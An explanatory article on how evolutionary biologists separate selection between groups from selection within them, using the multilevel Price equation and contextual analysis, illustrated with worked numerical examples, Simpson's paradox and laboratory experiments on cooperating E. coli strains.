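# Price equation partitions and contextual analysis: how to detect selection at the level of groups

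## What it means for selection to act on individuals or on groups

Natural selection changes a population when individuals with one trait leave more offspring than individuals with another. Many species also live in groups, such as families, herds, colonies or tribes, and some groups do better than others. A trait may therefore spread because it helps the individuals that bear it, because it helps their groups, or both. Evolutionary biologists have two statistical methods for distinguishing these possibilities. The multilevel Price equation splits evolutionary change into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. Contextual analysis uses regression to test whether an individual's group affects its success after accounting for the individual's own trait. The two methods sometimes give different answers about whether group selection occurred, even when applied to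 the same data.

The hard case is a trait that harms its bearer but helps the bearer's group. Charles Darwin raised it in *The Descent of Man* (1871), which the biologists Wilson and Wilson treat as the source of the problem's founding statement. Darwin wrote that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over the other men of his tribe, yet a rise in that standard gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank 2013) recounts how the geneticist R. A. Fisher met the same difficulty in insects that taste bad. The species benefits when a predator learns to avoid nasty larvae, but the larva it learned from is usually dead, so it is hard to see how being a little nastier than average could benefit the individual. Fisher suggested that the nearby larvae, which do benefit, are probably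 the victim's brothers and sisters.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes how biologists for much of the early twentieth century commonly assumed that selection would favour whatever was good for the species, even when it was bad for the individual. By the 1960s this conflict of interest was clear, and biologists had two competing explanations for costly help. Kin selection theory held that it spreads because it goes to relatives, who tend to carry the same genes, while group selection theory held that it spreads because groups with many helpers outgrow groups with few. Gardner now regards these as two descriptions of one process. Even if that is right, one still has to measure how much of a given change is due to selection on individuals and how much to selection on groups.

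### Eight individuals in two groups

A population with two groups of four members is enough to show the problem. Three members of group A carry the trait, and one member of group B does. All the worked examples that follow use this population and differ only in the rule that sets fitness.

Each individual has a trait value, x, which is 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. The average of x is therefore the proportion of carriers, here 0.5 (Okasha 2004, *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*). The group mean, X, is the average of x within a group, which is 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B. Variance measures how spread out values are, as the average squared distance from their mean. The variance of x across all eight individuals is 0.25, which is the sum of the variance of the group means, 0.0625, and the average variance within groups, 0.1875. So three quarters of the variation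 is within groups and one quarter is between them.

Fitness, w, is the number of descendants an individual leaves over the period studied. Suppose everyone starts with one offspring, and each carrier gives up one of its own and adds two to the total of every member of its group, including itself. Then w = 1 − x + 8X. Suppose also that offspring always match their parents.

| | Carriers / non-carriers | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Total offspring | Carriers' share, before → after |
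|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 / 1 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Group B | 1 / 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.25 → 0.18 |
| Both | 4 / 4 | 5 (average) | 4 (average) | 36 | 0.50 → 0.56 |

The proportion of carriers falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because group A, where most of the carriers live, produces 25 of the 36 offspring. Selection therefore appears to oppose the trait if we look at either group alone, but to favour it if we look at the whole population.

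Carriers in this example are worse off only relative to their groupmates. Each gives up one offspring but gets two back from its own contribution, so its absolute fitness rises. Biologists call a trait strongly altruistic if it lowers the bearer's absolute fitness. Kaplan, reviewing Okasha's 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, reports its result that strong altruism can evolve only if groups form assortatively, with carriers tending to end up beside other carriers. The population of eight has no such tendency, since on average half of an individual's three groupmates are carriers, whether or not it is a carrier itself. A strongly altruistic trait would therefore decline in this population.

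The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other. In the table, the covariance of fitness with the trait is 0.25. A regression coefficient is the slope of the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, and it equals their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The trait's variance is also 0.25, so the regression coefficient of fitness on the trait is 0.25/0.25 = 1. This matches the table, where carriers average one more offspring than non-carriers (five versus four).

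A partial regression coefficient is the slope on one predictor with the other predictors held fixed. Holding the group mean fixed means comparing carriers with non-carriers in groups of the same make-up. The slope is then −1, because a carrier leaves one fewer offspring than a non-carrier in the same group. Without the group mean as a predictor, the slope is +1, because carriers belong, on average, to groups with a higher mean (0.625, against 0.375 for non-carriers), and in this example members of such groups leave more offspring.

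Heredity, the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents, can also be measured by a regression slope, that of offspring trait on parent trait. The slope is 1 when copying is perfect. Heredity is separate from selection, so even large fitness differences in one generation have no effect on the next if offspring do not resemble their parents.

### The simple Price equation

George Price was a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and at IBM before turning to evolutionary theory in London. In the two-page paper *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) put selection and heredity into one formula. With bars for population averages and E for "the average of", the simple Price equation is

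Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄ + E(w Δx)/w̄

where Δx̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, and Δx is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring. (Most authors write z where x stands here.)

A parent with fitness w contributes w offspring whose average trait is x + Δx, so the average in the new generation is E[w(x + Δx)]/w̄. Subtracting the old average, x̄, gives the change, [E(wx) − w̄x̄]/w̄ + E(wΔx)/w̄. The expression in square brackets is the covariance of w and x by definition.

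The covariance term is the change due to some parents leaving more offspring than others. In the table it is 0.25/4.5, or 0.056, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The transmission term is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. It is zero in the table because copying is perfect. If one in ten of the carriers' offspring instead lost the trait, for example through mutation, then 18 of the 36 offspring would carry it, and its frequency would stay at 0.5. The covariance term would still be 0.056, but the transmission term would be −0.056.

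"Transmission" is a slightly misleading name. As Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, the term covers everything the covariance leaves out, including changes in the environment that alter what offspring look like. The equation also doesn't require parents and offspring in the biological sense. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates this with one of Price's own examples, a shopper picking good apples from a grocer's stall. The apples on the stall are the first population, those in the basket are the second, and each chosen apple is its own descendant. The covariance term captures the effect of the shopper's choices, and the transmission term captures any bruising from handling.

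Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, show that the two terms do not in general measure how much change selection and transmission each caused. They compare what happened with what would have happened without one of the factors. In the case where one offspring in ten loses the trait, the carriers' share would have risen by 0.056 without the losses, so the losses made a difference of −0.056. Without the fitness differences, with all eight individuals leaving 4.5 offspring each, the share would have fallen by 0.05, so selection made a difference of +0.05. The two differences do not add up to the actual change, which was zero. This is because the two factors interact: the fitter parents, here the carriers, are also the ones whose offspring lose the trait. Faithful copying removes this complication, which is a good reason to keep the transmission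 term at zero while separating selection on groups from selection on individuals.

The equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds for any population, whatever the causes at work. It holds even when fitness depends on the trait in a complicated, curved way. The covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance of the trait, and as Gardner notes, this product is correct however badly the line fits the individual points. The equation also holds when the trait has no effect on fitness. If tall animals leave more young only because they happen to have better eyesight, height and fitness still covary and average height still rises. Okasha treats a positive covariance as evidence that the trait affects fitness, but he allows that further facts can overturn it.

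Some biologists think the Price equation is useless because it is an identity. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent, which they considered true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the advice is very helpful to a child who has never seen the game, because the child learns from it what winning means. On this view, the equation defines selection but does not predict it. Price seems to have held a similar view, writing that the covariance form had no advantage for numerical calculation but a great advantage for reasoning about evolution.

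The critics are right that the equation cannot forecast evolution without a model of the population; it can only describe what the model produces. In the population of eight, the equation gives a rise of 0.056 in the carriers' share in the first generation. The next change depends on how the 36 offspring form groups, which the equation does not specify. If the two groups stay apart and the same fitness formula still applies, the carriers' share climbs to about 0.62 in the third generation and then starts to fall, because by then nearly everyone descends from group A, and the carriers' share within that group is falling. If the offspring mix and form new groups each generation, the outcome may be quite different.

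### Two ways to count a group's success

Biologists distinguish two approaches to multilevel selection, called multilevel selection 1 and 2, or MLS1 and MLS2. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, separates them by how they measure a group's fitness. In MLS1, the approach used so far, fitness is the number of offspring individuals the group's members produce. In MLS2, it is the number of offspring groups, such as those formed when a beehive swarms or a tribe splits. MLS1 is used to explain the spread of an individual trait in a population that lives in groups, while MLS2 is used to explain the spread of a kind of group.

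The two counts can rank groups differently. A group that triples its membership and splits into two does better by the first count, but worse by the second, than a group that doubles its membership and splits into three. Okasha (2006) treats MLS1 and MLS2 as distinct causal processes, and holds that the evolution of multicellular life involved a shift from one to the other, as loose clusters of cells became organisms that reproduce as wholes. Bourrat disagrees, arguing that if a group consists of nothing but its members, its output of groups cannot in the long run be independent of its members' output of individuals, except in special cases where groups can grow without limit and size doesn't affect how many daughter groups they leave. In the example above, one lineage's groups get larger every generation and the other's get smaller, which could hardly continue for long. Bourrat's argument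 seems persuasive over long periods. Over a few generations, which is what most data cover, the counts can still rank groups differently, so researchers have to say which one they are using.

Biologists mostly apply the multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis to MLS1. The population of eight is also an MLS1 case, because the question is why carriers became more common, which can be asked even if neither group reproduces as a group.

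### From Price to contextual analysis

Alan Robertson had published a version of the covariance formula in 1966, without the transmission term. At the end of his 1970 paper, Price promised to deal with harder cases, including group selection, and in 1972 he did so by splitting the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. W. D. Hamilton, who had worked out the theory of kin selection in the 1960s, applied this split to altruism in 1975 and described it as a "formal separation of levels of selection". According to Frank, essentially all modern discussion of group selection traces back to those two papers.

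In the 1980s, the philosopher Elliott Sober, the biologist Leonard Nunney and others questioned this separation. They noticed that groups can differ in fitness merely because some contain more of the fitter individuals, which few people would call group selection. Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed contextual analysis as the remedy. They borrowed the name and the idea from the social sciences, and built on a regression technique that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold had introduced in 1983 to distinguish traits that affect fitness from traits that are merely correlated with those that do. Heisler and Damuth added properties of the group to the predictors.

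Okasha compared the two methods in 2004 and judged contextual analysis better on theoretical grounds. By the 2006 book, Okasha had found cases where contextual analysis also indicates group selection when there seems to be none, and concluded, in a line Kaplan quotes, that "there cannot be a fully general solution" to the problem of dividing evolutionary change by cause. Others, including Gardner, reject contextual analysis altogether. Gardner objects that it explains only the fitness of individuals, treating the group as part of their surroundings, and that this is not what group selection traditionally meant. On Gardner's view, selection acts on groups when they differ in fitness and those differences are associated with differences in a trait, which is what the between-group part of Price's covariance measures.

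## The multilevel Price equation: change between groups and change within them

The simple Price equation takes no account of who lives with whom. The multilevel version uses the same trait values and fitnesses, and adds one more fact about each individual, the group it belongs to. Let W be the mean fitness of a group's members, just as X is the mean of their trait values. Price's 1972 result is then

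Cov(w, x) = Cov(W, X) + E[Cov(w, x) within groups]

The first term on the right, the between-group term, is positive when groups with more carriers have higher mean fitness. The second, the within-group term, is the covariance of fitness and trait within each group, averaged over all the groups. It is negative when carriers leave fewer offspring than their groupmates.

### Deriving the two terms

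We first assume that all groups are the same size. A covariance equals the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so Cov(w, x) = E(wx) − w̄x̄. In the derivation, we work with E(wx).

1. With equal groups, the average of wx over the whole population is the average of the groups' own averages of wx.
2. Inside any one group, the definition of covariance applies again. The group's average of wx equals WX plus the covariance of w and x among its members.
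3. Averaging over groups therefore gives E(wx) = E(WX) + E[Cov(w, x) within groups]. Now subtract w̄x̄ from both sides. Since w̄ and x̄ are also the averages of W and X, E(WX) − w̄x̄ is Cov(W, X), and the result follows.

Gardner identifies this as an application of the law of total covariance, which holds for any two quantities measured on individuals in groups. If offspring match their parents, dividing both terms by mean fitness gives the change in the average trait, as in the simple equation.

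A group of 20 contributes more individuals to the population average than a group of 12, so both the covariance between groups and the average of the covariances within them must weight each group by its number of members. The weight is the group's size at the start of the period, because W already includes the group's growth and weighting by final size would count that growth twice.

Hamilton reached the same result in 1975 by a different route, which helps to explain what he meant by a "formal separation of levels of selection". Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, goes through the argument, which begins by treating each group as a parent in the simple Price equation, with trait X and fitness W. The covariance term is then Cov(W, X). The transmission term is the average of WΔX, where ΔX is the change in the proportion of carriers within the group. That change itself results from selection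 among the group's members, and applying the simple equation again within the group shows that WΔX is the within-group covariance. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, makes the general point that transmission at one level is itself an evolutionary event, which one can divide again, and can keep dividing if there are groups within groups.

The separation is formal in the sense that neither term depends on what the other measures. The between-group term depends only on group means, so it would stay the same if the members of a group swapped fitnesses among themselves. The within-group term depends only on how groupmates differ from each other, so it would stay the same if every member of one group gained one extra offspring.

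Passages reproduced in *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) show that Hamilton started from Darwin's unsolved problem of self-sacrifice within a tribe. The two terms of the multilevel Price equation measure both parts of that problem, the loss within tribes and the gain between them.

### A trait that declines in both groups and spreads overall

Take the same eight individuals as before, with three carriers in group A and one in group B, and let fitness be w = 2 − x + 5X. Everyone starts with two offspring. Each carrier gives up one of its own and adds 1.25 to the total of every member of its group, including itself. (Fractions of an offspring are expected numbers.)

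| | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Mean fitness | Total offspring | Carriers' share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4.75 | 5.75 | 5 | 20 | 0.75 → 0.7125 |
| Group B | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3 | 12 | 0.25 → 0.1875 |
| Both | 4.125 | 3.875 | 4 | 32 | 0.5 → 0.515625 |

Group A is 1 above the average fitness of 4 and 0.25 above the average trait value of 0.5, and group B is below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the deviations is 0.25 for each group, so the between-group term, Cov(W, X), is +0.25. Within each group, a carrier leaves one offspring fewer than a non-carrier, so the slope of fitness on the trait is −1. Multiplying this slope by the trait's variance within each group, 0.1875, gives a within-group term of −0.1875. The two terms add up to 0.0625, and dividing by the mean fitness of 4 gives 0.015625, which equals the rise in the table.

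Each term is a slope multiplied by a variance. Averaging the fitness rule over a group gives W = 2 + 4X. The slope between groups is 4 rather than 5 because a group with more carriers also bears more of the cost. The variance between groups is 0.0625, a third of the variance within them. The trait can therefore spread only if the slope between groups is more than three times as steep as the slope within them, and here it is four times as steep. In the first worked example, where the group benefit was larger (w = 1 − x + 8X), the within-group term was also −0.1875, but the between-group term was +0.4375.

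*The Price Equation* (2015), a set of notes on the Luther College website, gives a more intuitive version of the sum, starting from each group's share of the population. Group A's share rises from one half to 20/32, or 0.625, and group B's falls to 0.375. If the proportion of carriers inside each group had stayed the same, the overall proportion of carriers would have risen by 0.125 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.0625, which is the between-group part. The within-group part comes from carriers becoming rarer in both A and B, which takes away 0.0469 and leaves the same 0.0156.

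### Simpson's paradox

This pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every subgroup weakens, disappears or reverses in the combined data. Carriers average fewer offspring than non-carriers within each group but more in the two groups combined (4.125 against 3.875), because most carriers live in the more productive group.

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted women to its graduate programs at a lower overall rate than men. This suggested discrimination, but the gap vanished when researchers looked at each department separately. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used this case as an analogy for altruism in a population divided into groups.

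Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, thinks the analogy with Berkeley admissions is poor. Groups of altruists do well because their members are altruists, whereas women's applications supposedly did not cause the Berkeley departments' low admission rates. If the university had deliberately given fewer places to departments that were popular with women, he adds, that would have been discrimination. Gardner is right about the causes, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The combined figure was misleading at Berkeley, but in evolution it is the actual change in the population, and someone who looked only inside the groups would get the direction of that change wrong.

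### Why the rise does not last in separate groups

Now suppose the two groups never mix and the same fitness rule applies in every generation. The table tracks the descendants of A and B.

| Generation | Population descended from A | Carriers in A | Carriers in B | Carriers overall | Share of trait variance that is between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 25% |
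| 1 | 63% | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.516 | 26% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.534 | 22% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.540 | 15% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 9% |

As under the earlier fitness rule, carriers gain at first and then decline. By generation 5 their share is 0.491, lower than at the start. With slopes of 4 between groups and −1 within them, the two terms cancel when one fifth of the variance is between groups (last column). The carriers' share rises when the fraction is above one fifth and falls when it is below. Group A's success reduces the variance between groups, because once its descendants have taken over, most of the remaining differences are between members of A.

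The step from generation 1 to generation 2 also shows why the weights matter, because the groups by then have 20 and 12 members. The weighted calculation gives the correct rise of 0.018. Counting the two groups equally would give 0.026, over 40% too much.

Khan describes the same problem starting from a group made up only of altruists. With no variation, the group has no selection within it, and it can expand at the expense of selfish groups as long as it keeps outsiders out. Once a single selfish individual gets in, its descendants spread through the group. The group may keep growing for a while, and altruists may even keep becoming more common in the whole population, but they eventually lose to selfish individuals unless new groups form.

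### What regrouping has to supply

For the carriers to keep spreading, something has to restore the variance between groups. Chance can do this if all the offspring leave their groups, mix, and settle at random in new groups of n. Small random samples differ from each other, and the expected variance of their means is the total variance divided by n. In groups of four, one quarter of the variance is between groups, the same share as in the population of eight. That is more than one fifth, so carriers would go on spreading until nearly everyone was a carrier, provided the population was large and regrouped this way every generation. If each carrier still contributed five offspring in total, the two terms would cancel in groups of five, and carriers would decline in groups of six or more.

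Group size matters here because a carrier receives a share of its own contribution. For the one offspring it gives up, it gets back 1.25 in a group of four, one in a group of five, and less than one in larger groups.

Hamilton considered a harder case, in which an altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units in total to the other members of its group. He began with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's model, in which maturing individuals scatter and form new groups at random. If p is the proportion of altruists, the between-group and within-group terms then add up to −kp(1 − p), which is negative however large K is. Random grouping creates variance between groups, but altruists gain nothing from their own altruism and on average receive as much from others as non-altruists do, so only the cost changes the proportion of altruists.

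Hamilton then supposed that similar individuals tend to settle together. He introduced F, the correlation between the trait values of two members of the same group. As F rises, more of the variance lies between groups and less within them, and at F = 1 every group is uniform. The sum of the two terms becomes (FK − k)p(1 − p), so altruism spreads if K/k > 1/F. If F is 0.25, for example, the benefit to the others must be more than four times the cost. Relatives living together are one source of this correlation. In a passage that *Hamilton on group/kin selection* quotes, Hamilton calls kinship just one way of getting a positive association between the genes of giver and receiver, and writes that "it is this positive regression that is vitally necessary for altruism".

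Regrouping must therefore keep producing groups that differ in their proportion of carriers. If the trait is strongly altruistic, regrouping must also bring carriers together more often than chance would.

### Regrouping bacteria in the laboratory

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested this with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producer cells make a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Cells of the other strain respond to the molecule but do not make it. They get the protection without using resources to make the molecule, so they grow faster than producers in the same culture. The producers also make a fluorescent protein, which let the researchers count the two strains.

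In each of 21 trials, the researchers prepared cultures at twelve proportions of producers, from none to all, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. The proportion of producers did not increase in any of the mixed cultures. But the cultures that started with a higher proportion of producers grew larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between starting proportion and final size. In 19 of the trials, they then combined equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures and found that the overall proportion of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

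The Price equation shows how producers can become more common overall while declining within every group. Suppose three equally large groups start with 75%, 50% and 25% producers, and the producers' share falls by five percentage points in each. The groups grow by factors of 4.5, 3 and 1.5, respectively. The between-group term is +0.25 and the within-group term is −0.15. Dividing their sum by the mean growth factor of 3 gives an overall rise in producers from 50% to 53.3%.

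The result depended on how long the cultures grew. When they grew until they ran out of room, those that started with 20% and 80% producers ended up at similar sizes, so the between-group term shrank and the overall gain disappeared.

The researchers had set the proportions in these trials themselves. To test whether chance could set them instead, they diluted an equal mixture so heavily that each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells. When the average number of founders was small enough, the producers' overall share rose in a single round. The team then started again with 10% producers and repeated the cycle of diluting, growing and pooling five times, with an average of two to three founders per well. By the end, more than 95% of the cells were producers.

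Hamilton's negative result does not apply here, even though founders arrive in the wells at random, because the founders multiply before the antibiotic arrives. Their growth puts cells of the same type together without any cell having to recognise another. If a well has n founders that grow equally, two cells taken from it at random come from the same founder about one time in n. F is then about 1/n, and Hamilton's condition becomes K/k > n. With two or three founders, the benefit to others only has to exceed two or three times the cost.

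The experiment is strong evidence that regrouping is enough to reverse the direction of selection, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in nature, since the researchers designed the strains and did the regrouping. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to expect such reversals in nature, because many microbes live in local populations that continually form, grow and disappear, and that may expand from a handful of cells to billions. In models of such populations, the overall share of cooperators rises for a while during growth and then falls, much as in the table of generations above. Experiments with *Pseudomonas putida*, a bacterium that releases a substance for gathering iron, showed the same qualitative pattern. A life cycle that breaks up the populations and founds new ones can make repeated use of the temporary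 rise.

### Cooperators that kill themselves

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a more extreme test in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*. Their cooperators are *E. coli* cells that burst when an antibiotic is present, releasing an enzyme that breaks it down. The cheater strain lacks both the enzyme and the self-destruct mechanism.

The outcome depends on the make-up of the group. In a group made up only of cooperators, most cells die, but a few survive in the cleaned-up medium and regrow. A group made up only of cheaters stays suppressed. In a mixed group, the cooperators burst, and the cheaters recover first and take over almost completely. Cooperators therefore leave descendants almost only in pure groups, and making up a larger proportion of a mixed group does not help them.

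If pure groups of cooperators and mixed groups produce the same number of cells, the outcome depends on how common each kind of group is. When cooperators make up half of the starting population, they gain if pure cooperator groups outnumber mixed ones. Wen and colleagues put the threshold at an average of about 1.5 founders per group, counting empty groups, though solving their condition exactly gives 1.39. The threshold is higher when cooperators are rarer, about 2.6 founders when they make up 10% of the population, because rare cooperators lose little in mixed groups but gain a lot, relative to their numbers, when they found groups alone.

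The researchers tested the prediction with a robotic laboratory that distributed cells among hundreds of wells, let them grow, added the antibiotic and pooled the survivors. Starting from equal numbers, cooperators increased when there were fewer than 1.5 founders per well on average and decreased when there were more. The cooperators also persisted over several rounds. At an average of two founders, where cheaters would normally win, a higher dose of antibiotic favoured the cooperators. The enzyme in mixed groups cleared the larger dose less effectively, so the cheaters there grew less, while the yield of pure cooperator groups stayed about the same.

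The multilevel Price equation can already describe such extreme sacrifice, and Wen and colleagues use it to locate the threshold. They nevertheless present their account as an extension of group selection theory, which they think could not explain sacrifice this extreme. The between-group term arises because groups that contain cooperators survive the antibiotic and groups of cheaters do not. The within-group term comes from mixed groups, where the cooperators disappear. When groups have very few founders, mixed groups are rare, so the within-group loss is small. The paper's new contribution is to show that chance alone can produce enough pure groups to sustain a trait that kills most of its bearers.

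### Identical terms from different causes

In all these cases, the two terms are exact, given the trait values, the fitnesses and the groups. It follows from the arithmetic alone that the overall rise depended on the groups differing in mean fitness. If the two groups of four had had the same mean fitness, the between-group term would have been zero, and the carriers' overall share would have fallen because it fell within both groups.

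The multilevel Price equation does not explain why the groups had unequal output. Okasha and Otsuka stress that interpreting its terms as the effects of separate causes always goes beyond the mathematics. Groups may differ in output merely because some contain more of the fitter individuals, a possibility that led Heisler and Damuth to propose contextual analysis. Gardner warns that carriers may also happen to be better off for unrelated reasons, such as age or location.

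In the population of eight, suppose that carriers help nobody and that the trait reduces its bearer's offspring by one. Group A lives on rich ground, where a non-carrier leaves 5.75 offspring, and group B on poor ground, where a non-carrier leaves 3.25. Every figure in the altruism table stays the same, and the two terms are again +0.25 and −0.1875. The two cases would differ only later, if the offspring mixed and formed many new groups of four at random. Helpers would benefit their new groups too and continue to spread. Carriers that help nobody would be no more likely than anyone else to settle on rich ground again, and on average their share would start to fall.

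## Contextual analysis: telling group effects from by-products of individual selection

A trait that helps only its bearer, as good eyesight might, also produces a positive between-group term. Suppose each carrier in the population of eight leaves four offspring and each non-carrier two, whichever group they live in, so that w = 2 + 2x. Group A, with three carriers, leaves 14 offspring, and group B leaves 10, so their mean fitnesses are 3.5 and 2.5. Each group is 0.5 away from the overall mean fitness of 3 and 0.25 away from the mean trait value, so the between-group term is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The within-group term is the slope of 2 times the within-group variance of 0.1875, which is 0.375. A quarter of the total therefore appears as change between groups, although no individual has affected any other and the trait would have spread just as fast if all eight had lived alone.

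Okasha calls such a difference between groups a cross-level by-product, since it arises only because some groups contain more of the fitter individuals. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) uses the term "non-social" for traits like this one, where an individual's fitness does not depend on its groupmates' traits.

Groups don't have to be real for the between-group term to be positive. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, notes that anyone can divide an ungrouped population into arbitrary groups on paper and calculate the between-group and within-group terms. If the trait helps its bearers and the invented groups differ in their proportion of carriers, the between-group term will be positive. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call such collections pseudo-groups.

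### Fleet deer and fast zebras

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, trace this problem to the biologist George Williams, who in 1966, before the Price equation, contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. If each deer runs fast because speed saves its own life, a herd of fast deer will outlast a herd of slow ones, but that benefit to the herd is not why speed evolved. Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit and reserved the term "group adaptation" for features that evolved because they benefited the group.

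Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, gives a more extreme example, with one group of all fast zebras and another of all slow ones. In the population of eight, suppose all four members of group A are carriers and none of group B are, with w = 2 + 2x as before. Neither group varies internally, so the within-group term is zero and the between-group term is 0.5. If the two terms measured selection at the two levels, this would be pure group selection, even if each zebra's survival depended only on its own speed.

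Nunney made the same objection in 1985. According to Kaplan, Okasha used another of Sober's examples in the 2006 book to argue that a covariance between a group's average trait and its fitness is not enough to show group selection. However, researchers still label the covariance between groups "group selection" and the average covariance within groups "individual selection", as in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a paper on how cultural groups adapt their use of resources.

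Lehtonen thinks it is reasonable to speak of selection between groups when they differ in eyesight and therefore in output, as long as nobody concludes that eyesight is a group adaptation. This view is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether living in groups affected the outcome, which is often what people want to know.

Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to defend the Price partition by counting individuals as a group only if they affect each other's fitness. That rules out pseudo-groups, but Shelton and Michod describe an awkward consequence, which also troubled Okasha. When w = 2 + 2x, the eight individuals do not form groups, so there is no group selection. If we add a tiny group effect, so that w = 2 + 2x + 0.01X, they do form groups, and the between-group term rises from zero to about 0.126, even though nearly all of that still comes from eyesight.

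### Regression on the individual and its group

Heisler and Damuth wanted to know not only whether an individual's group helps to explain its fitness, but also which property of the group matters. In their regression, the group property is usually the group mean:

w = a + c1x + c2X + e

Here a is a constant. The individual effect, c1, is the slope on the individual's trait with the group mean held fixed, and the group effect, c2, is the slope on the group mean with the individual's trait held fixed. The residual, e, is the part of an individual's fitness that the other terms do not account for. The model is usually fitted by least squares, which means choosing a, c1 and c2 to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The residuals are then uncorrelated with both x and X.

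Two simpler slopes give the coefficients. Groupmates share the same X, so the slope of fitness on the trait within groups is c1. The slope of mean fitness on the group mean is c1 + c2, because members of a group with a higher mean have higher trait values on average and also a higher X. So c2 is the slope between groups minus the slope within them. For eyesight, the slope between groups is (3.5 − 2.5)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 2 and the slope within groups is also 2, so the group effect is zero.

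To find how much each effect contributes to evolution, we substitute the regression for w in the covariance term of the simple Price equation.

1. The constant a does not vary, so it drops out. This leaves Cov(w, x) = c1Cov(x, x) + c2Cov(X, x) + Cov(e, x).
2. The covariance of x with itself is its variance, and the residuals are uncorrelated with x, so the first term is c1Var(x) and the last is zero.
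3. Everyone in a group has the same X, and the average of x in the group is X, so the product Xx averages X² in each group. Averaging over the population and subtracting x̄² gives Cov(X, x) = Var(X).

The result is

Cov(w, x) = c1Var(x) + c2Var(X)

As before, dividing by mean fitness gives the change in the average trait if offspring match their parents. For eyesight, the individual part is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and the group part is 0 × 0.0625 = 0, so contextual analysis attributes the whole change to individual selection. The table compares the two methods on this trait and two others, using the original groups (three carriers in A and one in B).

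| Fitness rule | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only the bearer, w = 2 + 2x | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps all members equally, w = 2 + 2X | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Altruism, w = 2 − x + 5X | 0.25 | −0.1875 | 0.3125 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |

In each of the first two rows, group A leaves 14 offspring and group B leaves 10, so the between-group term is the same in both. But carriers leave twice as many offspring as their groupmates in the first row, and the same number in the second. The regression uses this within-group difference to work out how much of the between-group difference can be explained by the members' own traits.

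*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* is a typical application of contextual analysis. It related each male's fitness to his own aggression and to the average aggression in his pool, and counted group selection as present only if the average explained variation in fitness that his own aggression did not. The study used this method rather than the Price equation because a covariance between groups could be a by-product of selection on individuals.

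### How the two divisions are related

Each Price term is a slope times a variance, so we can write both with the coefficients of the regression (the variance within groups is Var(x) − Var(X)):

between groups: (c1 + c2)Var(X)

within groups: c1[Var(x) − Var(X)]

These add up to c1Var(x) + c2Var(X), the same total as in contextual analysis, so the two methods differ only in where they put c1Var(X). This is the cross-level by-product, the effect of individuals' own traits that shows up as a difference between groups. The Price equation includes it in the between-group term, while contextual analysis includes it in the individual part. For eyesight it is 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125, the entire between-group term.

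By-products can also be negative. In the altruism example, where group A bears more of the cost, the by-product is −0.0625. The between-group term of 0.25 therefore understates the effect of living among carriers, which contextual analysis estimates at 0.3125. If c2 = −c1, the by-product cancels the group effect and all groups have the same mean fitness. Contextual analysis still indicates group selection in this case, called soft selection, which is a problem for the method.

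Lehtonen uses the same algebra to connect both methods to kin selection. Let R be the share of the trait's variance that lies between groups, Var(X)/Var(x). Dividing the contextual formula by Var(x) shows that the trait spreads if c1 + c2R > 0. In the altruism example, this sum is −1 + 5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, the basic result of kin selection theory, which requires relatedness times benefit to exceed cost.

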